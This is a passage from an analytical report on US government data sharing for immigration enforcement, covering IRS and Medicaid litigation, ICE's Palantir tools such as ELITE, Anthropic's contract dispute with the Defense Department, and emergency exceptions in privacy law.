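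Kollar-Kotelly had already examined what happened in August and found that the IRS had not confirmed the addresses, that ICE had given no individual reasons, and that the request did not properly state the tax years. The IRS had also abandoned a long-standing policy without explaining why. ICE had named a single official as "personally and directly engaged" in more than a million criminal investigations. At one minute per case, 1.28 million cases would take that official over ten years of eight-hour working days. The government argued that an officer can be personally engaged in an investigation that begins with "a high-level view of agency data". That may describe how ICE works, but it gives "personally and directly" almost no meaning.

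The appeals court upheld Kollar-Kotelly's order in September on two of these grounds, the missing addresses and the single recipient. The government had argued that the February ruling protected it because that panel had held the agreement was not a decision courts could review. The September panel replied that the IRS had departed from the agreement, so its procedure was a separate decision. Judge Patricia Millett, who sat on both panels, had told the government's lawyer at the hearing that Romo's statement was "exhibit A" of the policy, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS-DHS Data Sharing Execution Questioned by Appeals Court*.

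Together, the two appeals rulings leave ICE a lawful but slow way to get addresses without a judge. Software could fill in a million forms, but ICE would still need officers who were actually working on the cases.

### The file on one computer

Kollar-Kotelly's order bound the IRS but not ICE, which was not a party to the case. Four community groups therefore asked the court in Massachusetts to stop ICE from using the addresses it already had.

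ICE told Talwani that a technical team had compared the tax addresses with the agency's list of 1.2 million people and identified about 33,000 "updated" addresses, which the judge took to mean addresses that differed from those in ICE's own records. If so, about 70 percent of the file was new to ICE, even though it could already search many other government and commercial databases. The team then gave a second group of analysts access to the data. Neither group was investigating the people on the list. ICE said the file had not yet been added to its main databases and was on the government computer of its "lead architect", an employee or contractor.

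Talwani ruled on 5 February 2026 that even this comparison was an unlawful use. She also doubted that ICE could keep the addresses out of civil cases, because the same officers decide during their first inquiries whether to seek a prosecution or simply deport someone. Her order bars ICE from viewing, copying, distributing or acting on the data. It also required ICE to give a copy of the order to the person whose computer held the file.

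The government appealed. According to Shaw's *Gov urges 1st Circuit to lift block on IRS-ICE data sharing*, it argues that the agreement covers only people with final deportation orders, that noncitizens must tell the government their current address anyway, and that fears of mistaken identity are speculative. The second point has some force, but an official who gets an address through the tax system still has to follow tax law.

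At the hearing on 7 October, the appeals judges repeatedly suggested that the government's use of the exception could let it target almost anyone's tax records, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026, so Talwani's order remained in force.

### Medicaid

In June 2025, while the IRS was still refusing ICE's requests, Medicaid officials sent DHS, ICE's parent department, data on enrollees in California, Illinois, Washington state and the District of Columbia. The Associated Press reported that the officials had raised legal and ethical objections, but that two advisers to the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., overruled them and gave them 54 minutes to comply. In July the government agreed to give ICE access to personal data on all 79 million Medicaid enrollees.

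Twenty states sued on 1 July. On 12 August Judge Vince Chhabria, in San Francisco, barred DHS from using those states' Medicaid data for immigration enforcement, mainly because the agencies had changed a long-standing policy without showing that they had thought it through. The agencies then set out their reasons, and on 29 December he let ICE use basic details of people living in the country unlawfully, such as their addresses, phone numbers, birth dates and immigration status. He kept the ban on health records and on data about citizens and lawful residents.

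ICE did better with Medicaid data than in the tax cases, largely because the law protecting Medicaid addresses is weaker. The government could rely on an immigration statute that requires federal agencies to share records of noncitizens' identity and location on request. Medicaid records have some legal protection, but no federal law restricts the release of Medicaid addresses in as much detail as section 6103 does for tax information. Once the agencies had explained their reasons, the states had little basis left for contesting the sharing of addresses.

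Court filings in July 2026 showed that, despite the limits that remained, Medicaid officials had improperly shared data about millions of people with ICE, which had passed it to the data-analysis company Palantir (Joffe-Block, 2026, *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*). In September Chhabria told the government and the states, by then 22, to agree on the scope of his order. Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* reports that he was unsure how it should apply to people brought to the country as children whose deportation the government has deferred. They have permission to stay for now but no permanent legal status, so a rule based on who is in the country lawfully does not clearly cover them.

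### Getting the data back

| Date | Tax addresses | Medicaid data |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | January 2025: the new administration expands deportations | January 2025: the same |
| Legal authority | Disputed: section 6103(i)(2) and the agreement of 7 April 2025 | Disputed at first; court accepts it for basic details on 29 December 2025 |
| Access | 7 August 2025 | June 2025 |
| Linkage | August 2025: ICE compares the addresses with its own list | Not public |
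| First use | None confirmed against an individual | Not public |
| First effective check | February 2025: IRS refuses; 21 November 2025: court order | 12 August 2025: court order, narrowed in December |

The challengers in Washington asked for an order 13 days after the IRS sent the addresses, and Kollar-Kotelly issued it 106 days after the disclosure. No court order applied directly to ICE for 182 days. In that time ICE could easily have loaded the addresses into its databases and sent officers to people's doors, and the judges had only its word that it had not.

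Courts can do the most to protect data before it is shared. Kollar-Kotelly required the IRS to give notice before making further disclosures so that the challengers could object. The appeals court approved this requirement because unlawful disclosures would probably be "difficult or impossible to remedy", according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*. By contrast, a different appeals court had suggested in the Social Security case that a later order to delete the data might be a sufficient remedy.

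After a transfer, a court can forbid the recipient to use the data, as Talwani did, but it depends on the recipient to identify that data. Identifying the tax addresses was fairly easy while they were in one file on one computer. ICE had promised to label them as restricted before adding them to its databases. If the labels were lost, an officer would see only a person's latest address, and neither the officer nor a judge could tell that it came from a tax return. The Medicaid data had already reached an outside company by the time the states learned of the mistake.

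A court can also order deletion. Section 6103 already requires agencies to return tax records or make them unreadable when they have finished with them, and Kollar-Kotelly told the Treasury to remind ICE of this. Neither she nor Talwani ordered ICE to delete the file at once. Deletion would not have reversed any arrests, and officers could still have remembered addresses they had seen. The threat of punishment may do more to prevent further transfers. In September the appeals court warned that the IRS was "on notice twice over" and that its staff could face heavy penalties for wilful disclosure.

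The exchange can also do harm even if ICE never uses an address. For decades the IRS encouraged immigrants without Social Security numbers to file returns and assured them that it would use the information only for tax. Some of these immigrants are now afraid to file. A coalition of 103 organisations opposed to the exchange cites an estimate by the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, that the policy could reduce tax revenue by more than $300 billion between 2026 and 2035.

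## AI as the joining layer: immigration enforcement tools and the limits set by AI companies

Addresses from Medicaid or the tax service are of little use to an immigration officer until someone joins them to ICE's own records and displays the result. ICE buys much of its software for this from the data-analysis company Palantir. In such a system, AI can write the code that connects databases, work out which records belong to the same person, and summarise the joined records or use them to rank people.

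### What ICE's AI does now

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) publishes a list of its AI uses. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), ICE has a Palantir coding assistant that helps staff debug software and query databases. An AI agent that connects two agencies' systems mostly on its own is still a forecast.

Since May 2025, immigration officers have used an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people by comparing their faces or fingerprints with agency records. When DHS published its list in January 2026, ICE had not finished assessing the app's impact or given people a way to contest a result. Language models have also identified people from unsigned writing in experiments, but ICE is not known to use them for this.

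Reading is the best documented of the three jobs. Since 2 May 2025, a language model has summarised tips from the public and suggested a category for each from a fixed list, according to DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*. Another model extracts addresses from criminal records and warrants. The use of a model to read everything in people's joined files and rank a whole population by suspicion is still a forecast. ICE does use software to decide whom to pursue first, but DHS says the software's language model only extracts addresses.

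### What ICE bought from Palantir

In April 2025 ICE ordered a system called ImmigrationOS. ICE wrote in its notice that it "urgently" needed software to streamline "selection and apprehension operations", especially for gang affiliates, violent criminals and people who had overstayed visas. The system also had to show who had left the country voluntarily, almost as soon as they left. OrangeSlices AI's *DHS ICE awards $30M Immigration Lifecycle Operating System* gives the order's value as $29,898,236.

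ICE added the ImmigrationOS work to an existing order for Palantir's case-management system without holding a competition. The order's potential value has grown from $95.9 million to $159.4 million, according to HigherGov, a contract-tracking site. ExecutiveGov's *Palantir Lands ICE Contract for ImmigrationOS Support* reports that ICE's deportation officers were using ImmigrationOS by late September 2025, when the agency awarded Palantir a further contract to maintain it.

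DHS later made a department-wide $1 billion agreement for Palantir's software, according to TechRadar's *Palantir awarded $1 billion DHS contract for AI and data analytics rollout*. In October 2026 ICE cancelled a competition for a system that tracks visa screening and moved the work to Palantir. Tang (2026), in *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition*, notes that the official justification gave no price or schedule, and that problems a 2022 audit found in the visa-screening records were still unresolved. Palantir will therefore receive records that still contain those problems.

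Extending an existing contract saves an agency months but makes it harder to leave the supplier. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) argues that ICE's dependence on Palantir should not itself justify skipping competition.

### An address and a score

Palantir also built ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement), which officers use to find people's addresses. It began operating on 7 June 2025, according to DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues could not establish whether ICE bought ELITE as part of ImmigrationOS.

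404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE* published a version of the manual in January 2026. An officer starts with a map of possible targets. Selecting one opens a file with the person's name, photograph, immigration number, birth date and address. The officer can add people to a list, and a supervisor approves the selections before a team goes out.

ELITE lists each address with its source and a confidence score out of 100. Cox (2026), in *USA*, reports two example scores from the guide, 98.95 and 77.25, and explains that the score depends on where the address came from and how recent it is. The sources include the health department (which runs Medicaid), the agency that handles visa and citizenship applications, and "CLEAR", probably Thomson Reuters' commercial database of that name. ELITE also draws on ICE's own enforcement database.

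ICE has not published any test of whether about 77 in 100 addresses with a score of 77.25 are right, so the score can't be assumed to mean a 77 percent chance that the person lives there. Even a perfect score would not show whether ICE may lawfully arrest the person.

### Woodburn, Oregon

The best evidence of how officers use ELITE comes from a lawsuit over arrests in Oregon. One officer testified that the app was "kind of like Google Maps" and that teams preferred places with many pins. *Repression as a service* (Skinner, 2026) quotes testimony that teams would skip a single house if the chance of finding the person there was about 10 percent.

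On 30 October 2025 ICE sent officers to an apartment complex in Woodburn, Oregon, a town with many farmworkers. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* recounts the judge's findings. An officer had called the site "target rich". The team read out number plates to a colleague, who looked up the owners. When a man got into a white van, the officers found that its registered owner was on a target list and followed the van without confirming who was driving. Another officer photographed a woman and searched for her face in the Mobile Fortify app. The first search returned a "similar person" and the second returned someone else. ICE detained her and took her to Tacoma, Washington, the same day.

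Agents detained more than 30 people in the raid. Immigration lawyers reached only five of them, and all five had been released by mid-December after courts found their detentions unlawful, according to OPB's *Five farmworkers released after Woodburn ICE detentions deemed unlawful* (2025).

Testimony in the case also indicated that ELITE's leads were, "generally speaking", "not accurate", and that its map showed anyone with an "immigration nexus". That could mean any past contact with immigration authorities, so the map could include people who had since become citizens. A senior ICE official told a trade show that officers could reach a list of 20 million people on their phones, according to 404 Media's *ICE Agents Have List of 20 Million People on Their iPhones*. ICE's broadest request to the tax service had covered 7.6 million. The map's broad criteria may help to explain the size of the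 list.

Myle reports in *ICE Agents Carry 20 Million Deportation Targets on Their iPhones* that the official, Matthew Elliston, also said ELITE had raised the success rate in locating targets from 27 to 80 percent. His figure could be consistent with the testimony if he counted only the leads that officers chose to pursue, since they pass over the weakest addresses. But the Oregon officers' testimony may be more reliable, because they gave it under oath and he was speaking at a trade show.

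Judge Mustafa Kasubhai ruled on 4 February 2026 that ICE may not arrest people in Oregon without a warrant unless the officer has first judged that the particular person is likely to escape. The government appealed in April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*. The order does not stop ICE from using ELITE.

| Date | ELITE |
|---|---|
| Trigger | January 2025: the new administration expands deportations |
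| Legal authority | No new law; existing statutes and data-sharing agreements |
| Access | Varied by source |
| Linkage | By 7 June 2025: ELITE becomes operational |
| First use | By October 2025: arrests in Oregon |
| First effective check | 4 February 2026: court restricts warrantless arrests, in Oregon only |

### Safeguards, and Palantir's reply

Federal rules require extra precautions for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. DHS decided that ELITE is not high-impact because its output is "limited to normalized address data" and officers check it. That may be accurate for the language model, which only extracts addresses from documents. But the map and the scores matter far more to the people they include, and if ordinary software produces them, the AI rules do not apply to the most important part of the tool.

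Loftus (2026) reports in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* that the government never published the privacy assessment the law requires for ELITE. Five ICE officials told Loftus that the app comes installed on every deportation officer's phone. One recruit said new officers could open it before passing a full background check.

Palantir (2026) answered its critics in a letter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. It said that ELITE finds the likely addresses of specific people, such as those with final deportation orders or serious criminal charges, and is not meant to identify places where many people might be detained. The company denied building a "master database" across federal departments. It said that each customer's system is separate, that agencies share data only under legal agreements, and that its software keeps a permanent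 log of everything users do.

Palantir is probably right that it runs no single database for the whole government, but ICE doesn't need one to consolidate data. It can bring health, immigration and commercial records into its own system, even if every other department's system stays separate. Palantir's account of ELITE's purpose is harder to reconcile with the sworn testimony from Oregon, although a customer can use a tool for something other than what it was designed for.

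The log covers only data inside the software. Joffe-Block reports that ICE passed the improperly shared Medicaid file to Palantir in a Microsoft Teams chat. In July ICE searched for copies of the file and found that half a dozen users still had one. An ICE official told the court that it was technically difficult to promise that ICE had found every version.

### Would coding agents speed this up?

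Coding agents can now do some very large programming jobs in days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude, Anthropic's AI model, translated about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days. Anthropic owns Bun, a tool for running and building JavaScript programs, and Sumner used a version of Claude that was not yet public, so most programmers could not have matched his result at the time. The new code works, though. Anthropic has used it in its own programming tool since June, and Willison (2026), an independent programmer, found evidence of it in his copy of the tool.

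Sumner had two advantages that a government agency usually lacks. His team already had all the code, so it didn't need anyone's permission, and Bun had a large set of automatic tests to check whether each translated part still worked. An agent that connects two agencies' databases can test whether the connection runs, but it has no test for whether two records for a woman called Kowalski belong to the same person.

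Programming was also a small part of the delay in several of the American cases. Of the 170 days that ICE waited for tax addresses, 129 passed before an official approved a request, and a coding agent could not have shortened that part of the wait. DHS launched its new citizenship check a week after signing the agreement with Social Security, so the software must have been nearly ready when the agreement was signed.

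Better code cannot supply a fact that nobody recorded, such as a naturalisation missing from a Social Security file. AI can repair some bad data, as ICE's address extraction shows, but only if the correct information is somewhere in the documents. Procurement can already be quick when an agency extends an existing contract, but it can be slow when rival departments must agree on what to buy.

Coding agents would probably help most where programmers are scarce or unskilled. To give two speculative examples, an agent might have saved months of work on Russia's conscription register, and one could let a small police force build connections between databases that it would now have to buy.

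### Anthropic and the Defense Department

AI companies could refuse to let governments use their models for surveillance. Anthropic tried this with the Defense Department. Its contract, signed in 2024 and renewed in 2025, barred the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to ASIS International's *Legal Report*.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the sequence of events from a later court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

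The government did more than end the contract. President Trump told federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Military contractors may not use Claude in their work for the department, though Amodei said they could still use it for other customers.

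The Defense Department argued that it could not let a private company dictate how it used its tools in a national security emergency, according to S&P Global. This argument is serious because voters can remove a government but not a supplier, and a commander needs to know that software won't be withdrawn in the middle of an operation.

The argument for Anthropic's term is that the law permits a great deal of surveillance. If agencies may buy Americans' phone locations without a warrant, an "any lawful use" clause would let the department use an AI model to analyze the movements of a whole city. Anthropic's term would forbid that, whatever the courts decided. The department had also accepted the term twice and could have bought from another company.

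Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and gave final judgment for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had wanted to make a "public example" of Anthropic for its "arrogance" (Fortune, 2026), and that this violated Anthropic's right to free speech. MeriTalk reports that she also found violations of due process and administrative law. But she accepted that the department was free to choose its own AI supplier.

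In the second case, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the department on 25 September, holding by two votes to one that it had "ample support" for excluding Claude under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic disagreed and was considering further review, while the government was expected to appeal against Lin's judgment. For now the department can keep Claude out of its systems, but the courts are divided on how far the government may penalise a supplier that refuses.

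### Can a supplier's refusal protect people?

One company's refusal is a weak safeguard, because the customer can go to another company. Some phone companies refused to help the National Security Agency after the 2001 attacks, but this made little difference to what it collected. AI models are easier to replace than phone networks. ICE's inventory entries describe "commercially available" language models, and extracting an address from a warrant doesn't require the most capable model. An agency can also run an open-weight model, which no supplier can switch off.

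The Apple–Google tracing system was a much stronger barrier than Anthropic's limits, because the two companies controlled the software on nearly all smartphones and prevented the data from being collected. Anthropic had neither advantage, since the Defense Department had other suppliers and already held or could buy any records it wanted to search.

A supplier also has to detect that a customer has broken its terms, which is difficult when each request looks like ordinary work and harder on secret military networks.

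A supplier's refusal can still delay an agency. The department allowed up to six months to remove Claude, which suggests that changing suppliers takes work. The dispute also brought the issue of mass surveillance to public attention before anyone had shown that the department was using Claude for it, whereas Americans learned of the bulk collection of phone records years after it began. If every leading supplier kept the same restriction, an agency would have to use weaker models, at least for a while.

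On 6 March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, proposed a clause for all federal AI contracts. According to Cloud Publica, the clause would allow the government to use AI for "any lawful government purpose", override conflicting terms and stop companies from refusing requests because of their own safety policies. A company that wanted to keep a limit like Anthropic's would then have to give up federal AI contracts.

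## What emergency law does to data rules

If AI suppliers must accept any lawful use of their models, agencies can use the models for any surveillance the law permits, and data laws commonly permit more in an emergency. In 1942, Congress had to lift the confidentiality of the census because the existing law had no exception for war. Most laws that keep records apart today have exceptions for danger or police work, so a government that wants to combine the records quickly may not need to change the law.

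| Exception | Who decides | What they must show | Time limit | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Act: law enforcement | The agency holding the records, after a written request | A lawful enforcement activity and the portion wanted | None | A court, if the person finds out and sues |
| Privacy Act: health or safety | The agency holding the records | "Compelling circumstances" | None | The same |
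| Tax code: imminent danger | The IRS | Danger of death or physical injury | None | A court, if the taxpayer sues |
| Tax code: terrorism | The IRS, after a written request; a judge for most of what the taxpayer supplied | Why the data may be relevant to a terrorist threat or attack | None since 2008 | The same |
| Phone and internet companies (US) | The company | A good-faith belief that someone could die or suffer serious injury | None | Congress, through yearly reports on some disclosures |
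| GDPR, Article 23 | National or EU legislators | That the restriction is necessary and proportionate | None fixed | Regulators and courts |
| European Convention on Human Rights, Article 15 | The national government | War or an emergency "threatening the life of the nation" | As long as the emergency strictly requires | The European Court of Human Rights, afterwards |

### The American exceptions

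The Privacy Act's law enforcement exception requires a written request from the head of an agency, but according to the Justice Department, the head can delegate this to officials as junior as a section chief. An agency can also publish a "routine use" that covers sending records to the police. A federal commission complained in 1977 that such routine uses evaded the stricter exception, but no court challenge on that ground has succeeded.

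The health or safety exception covers cases where there is no time to get consent. In 1982, a federal court in Michigan gave a plane crash and an epidemic as examples. The agency must send a notice to the person's last known address, but it does so when it discloses the record, so the notice can't prevent the disclosure. The White House budget office has advised that the person in danger need not be the person in the records. An agency could therefore release several people's dental records to identify one crash victim. It is unclear whether the exception would cover the records of everyone in a city during an epidemic.

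The tax code is stricter. If someone faces imminent death or injury, the IRS may warn federal or state police, but it may disclose only as much as the warning requires, according to the Justice Department's manual for prosecutors. The police can't use this clause to demand records. The terrorism clause lets agencies request information, and they can get a name and address without a judge's approval. But the recipients must be "personally and directly engaged" in the case, the same condition that ICE failed to meet in 2025.

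Police can send emergency requests without any legal process, as Meta's *Government Requests for User Data* explains, and phone and internet companies decide for themselves whether to answer. Verizon's *Transparency Reports* say the company requires a warrant for stored content such as text messages, except when someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Companies often have little more than the officer's word to go on. In 2021, Apple and Meta gave customers' details to hackers posing as police, Bloomberg reported in 2022.

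Eurojust (2025), the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, counted 28,608 emergency requests from EU authorities to eight internet companies in 2024, nearly 11 times as many as in 2018. Emergency requests rose from about 3 percent to 9 percent of all requests. Police may simply have learned that they can make such requests, and the count does not show how many of the emergencies were real.

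### The European exceptions

Article 23 of the GDPR lets legislators restrict people's rights to see, correct or erase their data when necessary for aims such as public security and public health. The law must specify its purposes, the data it covers and the safeguards. Under Article 6, a law that meets the same test of necessity can also override the purpose limitation rule and allow data collected for one purpose to be used for another. Intelligence work for national security falls outside the GDPR.

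Hungary tested Article 23 of the GDPR in May 2020, when a government decree suspended the deadlines for answering people's requests about pandemic-related data until the state of emergency ended. The European Data Protection Board said in June that an emergency alone does not justify such restrictions and that they need a definite time limit. Hungary ended the state of emergency about two weeks later, so the dispute was never fully tested.

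Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows a government to suspend some of its obligations, including the right to privacy, if it notifies the Council of Europe. Ten countries did so during the pandemic. Most did not need to, because the Convention's ordinary privacy article already permits interference that is lawful and necessary for security or health. Review under Article 15 is slow. Britain used the article in 2001 to detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial, and the European Court of Human Rights ruled the detentions disproportionate in 2009, four years after Britain repealed the power.

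### What a president can unlock

An American president can declare a national emergency by signing a proclamation, without having to prove anything first. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president must name the statutes whose special powers he intends to use. More than 100 such powers exist, but few concern personal data. A declaration doesn't suspend the Privacy Act, the confidentiality of tax returns and census forms, or the requirement for a court order under FISA.

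Three of the powers come closest:

- **Foreign transactions.** A 1977 law on economic emergencies lets the government demand records of transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. President Biden also used this law to protect data, by restricting bulk sales of Americans' sensitive records to countries such as China.
- **Hospitals.** If the health secretary also declares a public health emergency, he can waive penalties for hospitals that skip certain privacy steps, such as getting a patient's agreement before talking to relatives. The waiver generally lasts 72 hours after a hospital starts its disaster plan.
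- **Networks.** The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take over communications facilities, in some cases only if there is war or a threat of war. It doesn't mention customers' records, though a government that ran a network could probably reach them.

An emergency declaration may matter more as an argument than as a source of legal power. An agency could cite it as proof that circumstances are "compelling", and a judge might hesitate to disagree. President Bush relied on his claimed constitutional powers for the Stellar Wind surveillance program, so a list of emergency statutes would not have revealed its claimed legal basis.

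Presidents also keep ready-to-sign orders called presidential emergency action documents. Officials began drafting them in the 1950s for use after a nuclear attack, and the government has never published one. Papers obtained by the Brennan Center and other researchers indicate that early drafts provided for censorship and the detention of people considered dangerous. The Bush administration reviewed at least one based on the 1934 power over communications. Nothing public shows whether any of them would order agencies to combine their records.

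### Do temporary powers end?

National emergencies often outlast their causes. A declaration expires after a year unless the president renews it, but presidents have kept renewing the one that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979, and more than 40 emergencies were in force in 2025. Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but since a 1983 Supreme Court ruling the president has been able to veto the resolution.

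Expiry dates in surveillance laws have often failed to end the powers they cover. The PATRIOT Act set one for 16 of its provisions. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006, and the other two lapsed only in 2020. The tax code's terrorism clause was due to expire at the end of 2003. Congress extended it three times, let it lapse at the end of 2007 and made it permanent in October 2008. France ended its post-2015 state of emergency after two years, but first copied several of the emergency powers into ordinary law with a new expiry date, which parliament later removed. Nicola McGarrity and colleagues studied Australia's anti-terrorism laws in 2012 and concluded that expiry dates had done little to make parliament reconsider them.

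Some emergency measures do end. Canada's parliament let two police powers from 2001 expire in 2007, but restored them in 2013. Most of Britain's temporary Coronavirus Act expired on schedule in March 2022, and Congress ended the American COVID-19 emergency in April 2023.

These are well-known cases rather than a random sample, and there seems to be no systematic count of how many emergency data powers expire on time. *Pandemic Backsliding* (2021), by Amanda Edgell and colleagues, covers pandemic measures in 144 countries and treats the lack of a time limit as one kind of breach of democratic standards. But its data stops in December 2020, too early to show which measures ended.

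A plausible explanation for the difference is that nearly everyone felt the burden of lockdowns and wanted them to stop, whereas few people notice a search of their records. An expiry date makes legislators vote again but doesn't give them a reason to change their vote. Schneier and Cohn (2026) argue in *25 Years of Mass Surveillance Is Enough* that surveillance justified by the 2001 attacks has become a routine police tool.

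### Safeguards that work without obedience

Not having the data is the only safeguard that doesn't depend on officials' cooperation during a crisis. Officials can't hand over records of people's religion if nobody made any, and no decree can restore a file once every copy is gone. But a state that taxes incomes has to record them. Deletion also depends on officials, though on those in office before the crisis, and outsiders can rarely confirm that no copy survives.

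Decentralised storage protects data partly because each holder can refuse to hand it over, as several states did when the Justice Department demanded their voter rolls. It protects much less when all the holders answer to the same president. Encryption would strengthen the protection if someone outside the government held the key.

Criminal penalties, lawsuits, regulators and court approval all depend on someone obeying or enforcing the law. Under the law reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Unauthorized disclosure of information*, an official who wilfully discloses tax information commits a felony punishable by up to five years in prison. The Privacy Act provides only for a fine. But prosecutors answer to the president, who can pardon federal crimes, so the threat of prosecution works best on junior staff who doubt that a pardon would cover them.

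Courts are harder for a president to control, but people must first persuade a judge that they have suffered a harm that entitles them to sue. A 2021 Supreme Court decision made that more difficult, and appeals judges have used it against people challenging DOGE's access to their records. Requiring court approval before a transfer avoids much of this problem because the agency has to justify the transfer while the holder still has the data. This safeguard fails if the holder hands over the data without waiting for the judge.

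*Privacy, Trust, and Effective Government* (2026), from the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is a detailed plan for rebuilding the Privacy Act. It would abolish the exceptions for routine use and for employees who need a record, and stop presidents from creating new purposes for using data by executive order. Courts could order agencies to stop using data or delete it, and people could recover damages for distress. Congress would automatically receive activity logs from the riskiest systems. Officials could still cut off the logs, but Congress would see that they had stopped.

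But the plan would keep the scope of the Act's other exceptions, including those for law enforcement and for health or safety, so an agency could make an emergency request as easily as before. Narrower exceptions also might not limit section 1373, the immigration clause that the Supreme Court read in September as probably overriding secrecy rules in other laws. Congress would have to say that the new Act prevails. EPIC (2026), which supports the plan, blames the Act's weakness partly on agencies that deliberately ignore it, and better wording alone won't stop them from doing so.

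Trahan's office also proposes moving the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board into the legislative branch. The board, which condemned the NSA's phone-records programme in 2014, has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. President Trump dismissed its Democratic members in January 2025, leaving one Republican, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). A judge ruled the dismissals unlawful that May, but the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended the ruling while the government appealed.

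The appeals court then waited for the Supreme Court to decide a case about the Federal Trade Commission. On 29 June 2026, the justices held that Congress cannot bar the president from dismissing the commission's members without cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The privacy board's case was apparently still undecided in mid-November, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the appeals court to protect the board's independence.

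The board still publishes staff reports under rules for operating without a quorum. One report supported the government's section 702 powers in April 2026, and Senator Wyden told people not to "fall for it", according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). A regulator without a quorum may be worse than none, because its reports carry the authority of a board that no longer functions. Moving the board to Congress would protect its members from the president but leave them dependent on whichever party controls Congress.

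### When waiting costs lives

All these checks take time that some emergencies don't allow. A kidnapper can cross a state line while a detective waits for a judge. Palantir (2025), which sells software for joining data, told Trahan's office that the attacks of 2001 showed that fragmented data can pose grave security risks. Severe penalties for every unauthorised disclosure might also make officials too frightened to share a warning, as the wall between intelligence and prosecution did.

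An emergency exception can be fast without being broad. FISA lets the attorney general approve emergency surveillance immediately, but the government must apply to the court within seven days. If the judge refuses, the government generally cannot use what it collected. A similar rule for records would let an agency release one person's file immediately, but require it to log the release and justify it to a judge within a week. The agency could then help find a kidnapper without permanently linking everyone's tax and medical records.

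Wider emergency powers don't reliably save lives, either. In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt found that natural disasters of similar severity killed more people in countries whose constitutions gave the executive greater emergency powers. This is only a correlation, and it concerns disasters rather than data.

Epidemics are the hardest case for narrow exceptions, because officials may need data on thousands of people they can't name in advance. More than four years before COVID-19 arrived, South Korea had decided which records its health officials could demand. Legislators who write such a rule between emergencies have time to set an expiry date and require deletion, and nobody can accuse them of delaying the response.
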